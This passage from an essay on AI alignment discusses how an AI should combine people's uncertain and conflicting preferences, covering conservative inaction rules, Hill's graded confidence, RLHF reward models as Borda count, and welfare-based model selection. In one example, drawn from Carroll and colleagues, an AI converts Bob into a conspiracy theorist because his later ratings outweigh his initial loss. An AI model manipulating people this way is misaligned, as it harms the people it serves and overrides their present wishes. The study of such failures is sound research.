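Yudkowsky's remark about decisions that people haven't made yet suggests one justification for waiting. If Maya's idealized preferences depend on what kind of person she chooses to become, waiting lets her make that choice, as well as giving the AI information. An expected-value calculation gives no weight to her making the choice unless someone includes it in her utility. Another justification is that the AI's whole list of hypotheses may be wrong, in which case its probabilities understate the danger of acting. This supports asking a programmer about a strange result, but it is a weaker reason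 for doing nothing, because the same error could make inaction look safer than it is.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines a strict version of the agreement rule for an AI that can change what people want. The AI may follow a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another.

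In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob currently rates this at −100, but would rate it at +100 after the change. If the AI adds up his ratings as they occur, the later ratings soon make up for the first loss, so it converts him. Under the strict rule, it has to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each of the other seven can lead to a policy that one of the person's possible selves would consider worse than inaction. But they find that inaction is often the only policy that passes their own test, which leads them to ask whether such a system should exist at all.

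Under this rule, the outcome depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. The assistant will keep whichever booking was made first. It won't switch from dinner to the concert, because Maya and Tom might both hate the concert, and it won't switch from the concert to dinner, because they might both love the concert. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. For an AI that already runs a hospital's schedule, doing nothing could mean keeping the current schedule or switching off.

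A defender can reply that the strict rule prevents a bad series of changes. If each change leaves everyone at least as well off as before under every utility function in their set, no sequence of changes can leave anyone worse off than at the start under any of those functions. The value of this protection depends on where people start.

A bad default can even give control to the people who threaten the most harm. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky describes this problem, which he credits to Thomas Cederborg, in a bargaining scheme where a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would create heaven for all, the default is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. Ordinary people would be better off with a deal that gives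 them nothing, so the 1% could demand the entire future. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use this default.

Later in the same 2004 text, Yudkowsky doubts his own cautious rules and demotes them to optional features of a world that humanity might choose to live in. He fears that, as part of the AI's starting design, they would create too much inertia and require "unrealistic unanimity" before humanity could replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He also asks whether past generations should have a veto over the future, and suggests that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

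An AI can avoid letting people's present views veto their idealized preferences by consulting only the idealized ones. But the advice about cheesecake restores some of that veto, because one reason not to act on the distant selves' wish is that present people can't understand it.

### When a few odd hypotheses disagree

If every utility function has to agree, one far-fetched hypothesis can block almost any action. An AI would have to withhold a cure for Ron's pneumonia if it couldn't rule out that he would value illness after centuries of reflection. The AI could ignore hypotheses below some probability, but it would then need the probabilities it was trying to do without, and a tiny change in one of them could reverse its decision.

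Hill (2012), in *Confidence in preferences*, proposes a graded rule. A person orders the possible rankings of the options by how plausible each is as an account of their own preferences. This produces a series of sets of rankings, each containing the one before. The more important the decision, the larger the set that has to agree. The person doesn't have to assign probabilities to the rankings.

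Suppose that in the ranking the assistant finds most plausible, Maya loves music. In a less plausible one she enjoys it only as a hobby, and in a far-fetched one she comes to think concerts are a waste of life. To plan a single Saturday, the assistant might consult just the first two, which both favour the concert. To decide whether to sell her flat to pay for a career in music, it would consult all three, find that they disagree, and leave the decision to her. Hill compares this to a secretary who makes many decisions for her boss but refuses to make others without him.

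Sometimes the AI can't defer. Hill suggests choosing the option in which one has the most confidence. To find it, the AI drops the least plausible rankings until one option is best under all that remain. This answers the complaint that the rule gives no guidance in an emergency, but it can lead to reckless choices. Suppose an act is worth +1 under the most plausible ranking and −1,000 under one that is slightly less plausible. The AI drops the second ranking and acts, because rankings don't include how much is at stake. Maximizing expected value would rule out the act unless the second ranking had a probability below about 0.1%.

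The graded rule also assumes that the AI knows how important a decision is, but this depends on the values it is unsure about. If cheesecake has enormous value, for example, choosing lunch is a very important decision. If the AI judged a choice's importance separately under each hypothesis about values, it would have to consult far-fetched rankings even about lunch, and these could again block every action. It could use its best guess about values instead, but then it could treat a decision as trivial when a less plausible but correct hypothesis would make it very important. Hill leaves both the importance of a decision and the caution it calls for to the person deciding, so an AI's designers would have to set them before the AI knew what people value.

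## How trained reward models mix disagreement with uncertainty

The rules discussed so far require the AI to track how people differ separately from how uncertain it is about each person's preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common way of teaching language models what people want, records both in a single number.

### From many answers to one score

RLHF starts with a language model that can already write. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. After collecting many such choices from many annotators, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response y a score r(y). Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how often annotators pick one response over the other:

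odds of picking y over z = e^(r(y) − r(z)) to 1

Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If 60% of annotators pick y, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the best gap between the two scores is the natural log of 1.5, about 0.41. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared scale.

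The developers then train the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. This can make the model almost always write a response that only a modest majority of people prefer. In the idealized solution, training multiplies the model's odds of writing y instead of z by 1.5^β, where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the model originally wrote y and z equally often, β = 1 makes it write y 60% of the time, and β = 10 makes it write y 98% of the time.

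### Two towns with the same data

Suppose an assistant plans a holiday outing for a town of 1,000 people. Over the past year it asked each resident once, on different days, whether they preferred a concert or a hike, and 600 said a concert. Perhaps 600 residents always want the concert and 400 always want the hike. Or perhaps everyone's tastes change with the weather, so the whole town wants the concert on 60% of days and the hike on the rest. The assistant has to book before it knows the weather. As before, the outing that someone wants is worth 10 to them, the other is worth 0, and dinner is worth 4.

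| | Concert, expected average utility | Concert, expected minimum | Dinner, either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents disagree | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Residents agree, but the assistant is unsure what they want | 6 | 6 | 4 |

An assistant that adds utilities books the concert in both towns. One that uses the expected minimum utility should book dinner if the residents disagree and the concert if they agree, but the reward model has the same gap of 0.41 in both cases. Without a record of who said what, everyone's expected utility is 6 in both towns, so averaging before combining again hides the difference.

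Asking everyone again on another day would help. If the residents disagree, they will all repeat their answers. If their tastes depend on the weather, and the weather on the two days is unrelated, only 52% will repeat them. But 52% would also repeat their answers if each resident's tastes changed for private reasons, and the concert would then disappoint about 400 people on any day. To rule that out, the assistant has to compare answers that different residents gave on the same day.

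*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports proofs that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposite preferences. Under mild assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the population's mix of preferences.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

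If the reward model can give every response its own score and has enough data, it ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by their average chance of beating another response. At the best fit, each response's predicted average chance of winning equals its actual one, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. Responses with higher scores have higher predicted averages, so ranking by score gives the same order as Borda count.

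Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied this older result to RLHF. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the data, such as who is answering or on what day. In their example, a chatbot gives college admissions advice to students, most of whom come from high-income families. These students prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit each from this change and the other 20% lose 20 units each. The change wins 80% of the comparisons even though users lose 3.2 units on average.

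Their remedy is to learn a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of one score. They tested it on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm, and it detected where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing responses with widely spread scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But a wide spread shows only that scores depend on something the data doesn't record, which could be differences between people or changes that affect everyone.

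Later methods keep more of the disagreement. Some fit separate reward models to groups of annotators or estimate a few numbers for each user. Halpern and colleagues fit a small collection of reward models whose combined choices match the observed percentages. Their method would represent the 60% as a mixture of different values, whereas the Bradley–Terry model represents it as noise around a shared value. The percentages alone can't show which is right. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for a way of responding to which no alternative is preferred more than half the time on average. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, it mixes several responses. But when the only options are the concert and the hike, it always picks the concert in both towns.

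Borda count also depends on which candidates are in the data. Suppose 70% of people rank the options concert, hike, dinner, and 30% rank them hike, dinner, concert. The concert scores 0.70 and the hike 0.65. Adding a second, nearly identical dinner raises the hike's score to 0.77, so the hike wins. A duplicate concert could similarly change the result under variance normalization. This problem arises in RLHF because language models produce many paraphrases of the same response. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have many near-copies, but this requires defining how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

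A practical reward model can even violate unanimity. It computes all its scores from shared parameters, so improving its fit to one comparison can worsen its fit to another. Ge and colleagues proved that, when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the best overall fit sometimes ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the group ranking already respects unanimity.

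### Choosing a model by its effects on people

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimate each person's preferences separately and then choose a model by how it would affect everyone. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that person i's utility is a weighted sum of these, with weights θᵢ. For each choice the model will face, they take the difference in features between the two options and multiply it by the model's chance of picking the first option minus one half. The average over all the choices is the model's impact, ψ, and

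welfare of person i = θᵢ · ψ

The product is the sum of each weight times the matching part of the impact. A model that picks at random has an impact of zero, so welfare measures how much better or worse a person does than under random choice.

The achievable impacts form a convex set, and each person's welfare is linear in the impact. Maximizing a weighted sum of welfare is therefore a standard linear problem, even though welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters. If the designer adds a floor, such as a rule that nobody may do worse than under random choice, the best solution also maximizes a weighted sum that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

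Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that each person's expected welfare is the same under RLHF as under a model that answers each question by copying a randomly drawn annotator. They assume that the model sees the same mix of questions in training and in use, and that it chooses in proportion to its fitted probabilities, without the sharpening described earlier. In the town that disagrees, such a model would pick the concert 60% of the time and the hike 40%, for an average utility of 5.2. Always picking the concert gives 6 and picking at random gives 5, so the model achieves a fifth of the possible gain over picking at random.

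They tested their methods on four sets of human choices: which patient should get a kidney, which recipients should get donated food, which of two chatbot responses is better, and whom a vehicle should spare in the Moral Machine project's trolley problems. The last column below gives the share of the possible gain lost by letting a randomly drawn person decide, compared with maximizing total welfare. RLHF approaches the same result when each annotator answers consistently and everyone is equally likely to label any question. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question.

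| Data | Features | New answers predicted correctly | Majority margin | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses | 15 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is larger when people disagree more. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data were worse off than under random choice, whether the model maximized total welfare, used RLHF or copied a random person. Welfare floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

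The Moral Machine result is the least secure. The fitted preferences predicted only 60.1% of people's other answers, while guessing would get 50%. Errors in estimating each person's weights make people look more different than they are, so part of the 41.8% may reflect the researchers' uncertainty instead of real disagreement. The method cannot account for this because it uses only one best estimate for each person.

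The kidney data are more informative because people sometimes saw the same question twice. They changed their answer on 6.9% of the repeats. A majority margin of 0.66 corresponds to an average split of 83 to 17. If the repeated questions were typical and the split came only from people wavering, at least 17% of the repeated answers should have changed. Most of the split therefore seems to come from real disagreement between people.

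The method also treats consistency as strength of preference. Someone who always picks the same side gets larger weights than someone who is torn, and so more influence on the total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under RLHF, annotators whose choices are somewhat random can gain by answering as if they were more certain, which would hide their uncertainty from an AI designed to take it into account.

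### Ranking policies instead of adding rewards

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences. For each person, they measure the share of the AI's possible policies that the person likes less than the proposed one. Doubling the person's rewards doesn't change this share, so the method needs no normalization.

There are too many policies to list, so each one is represented as a point that records how often the AI would take each action in each situation. These points form a convex set, and the share of policies that a given policy beats in one person's view is measured as a fraction of the set's volume. The max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest share across people is as high as possible. Some policy always beats at least 36.7% of all policies in each person's view. The set's centre of gravity is one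 such policy, because any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex set leaves at least that fraction of the volume on each side.

In a simulation, an AI could inspect one of five warehouses at a time to prevent incidents, and each of five people cared about a different warehouse. The researchers gave each person's penalties a random scale. The Gini index, which measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 when the AI added the raw rewards, 0.29 when it maximized the lowest raw reward, and 0.02 when it used max-quantile. This shows how badly an AI can go wrong when rewards aren't normalized, but not that max-quantile is fairer than adding normalized rewards.

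The volumes also depend on how the assistant lists the actions. If Maya wants concerts and Tom wants hikes, max-quantile gives each of them half the Saturdays. If the assistant lists two identical concerts as separate actions, more of the possible policies consist mostly of concerts, so Maya needs more concerts to beat the same share of policies. Max-quantile then gives her 71% of the Saturdays.

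Procaccia also co-wrote the 2026 impact paper, which again uses a convex set of achievable results. Its main method returns to adding strengths of preference, though it also studies rules that count only which side each person takes on each question. Neither paper includes uncertainty about what a given person wants.

### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that annotators' choices often aren't the kind of preferences Harsanyi's theorem is about. An annotator who judges whether a response is harmful is applying a standard, not reporting what would be good for her. Users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, yet think on balance that nobody should build one. If most annotators don't notice a form of discrimination, giving every annotator's judgement equal weight will produce a model that discriminates.

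The paper proposes that people negotiate standards for each role an AI plays, such as an assistant or a driver. Copyright holders, for example, might get a veto over copying. It also argues that no computer could feasibly maximize humanity's combined preferences, and that no developer able to build such a system would have an incentive to do so.

But standards have to be combined too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that the written "constitutions" used to train some models are made by aggregating people's principles, and that someone still has to decide what to do when those principles conflict. Where people haven't reached an agreement, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests following the norms they would hypothetically agree on. However, what people would agree to is also an idealized preference, about rules instead of outcomes, and the AI would be unsure of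 it too. Agreeing on a few rules may still be much easier than agreeing on a ranking of every outcome, so the proposal could make the problem smaller, but it would still require combining people's views under uncertainty.

### Stated preferences and idealized ones

All the human data in this work record what people prefer or approve of now, and none of the methods estimates what those people would want if they knew more and thought more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers targets like CEV and finds it "far from clear" how to put them into practice.

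To model idealized preferences, researchers would need to follow the same people over time. They could ask each person some questions, provide relevant facts, opposing arguments and time to think, and then ask again. A comparison group would answer twice without any of this, since some answers in the kidney data changed anyway. People would also have to say whether they think their new answers are better, because persuasion and fatigue can change answers too.

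The pattern of changes would help separate uncertainty from disagreement. If learning the facts moved nearly everyone in the same direction, the AI's uncertainty about different people would be largely shared. If it moved groups apart, more reflection might increase the conflict. Researchers could then test whether their model predicts how new participants will change. A study lasting weeks or months could test an AI's predictions about short periods of reflection, but it would provide much less evidence about who we might become after the years of growing up together that Yudkowsky had in mind.
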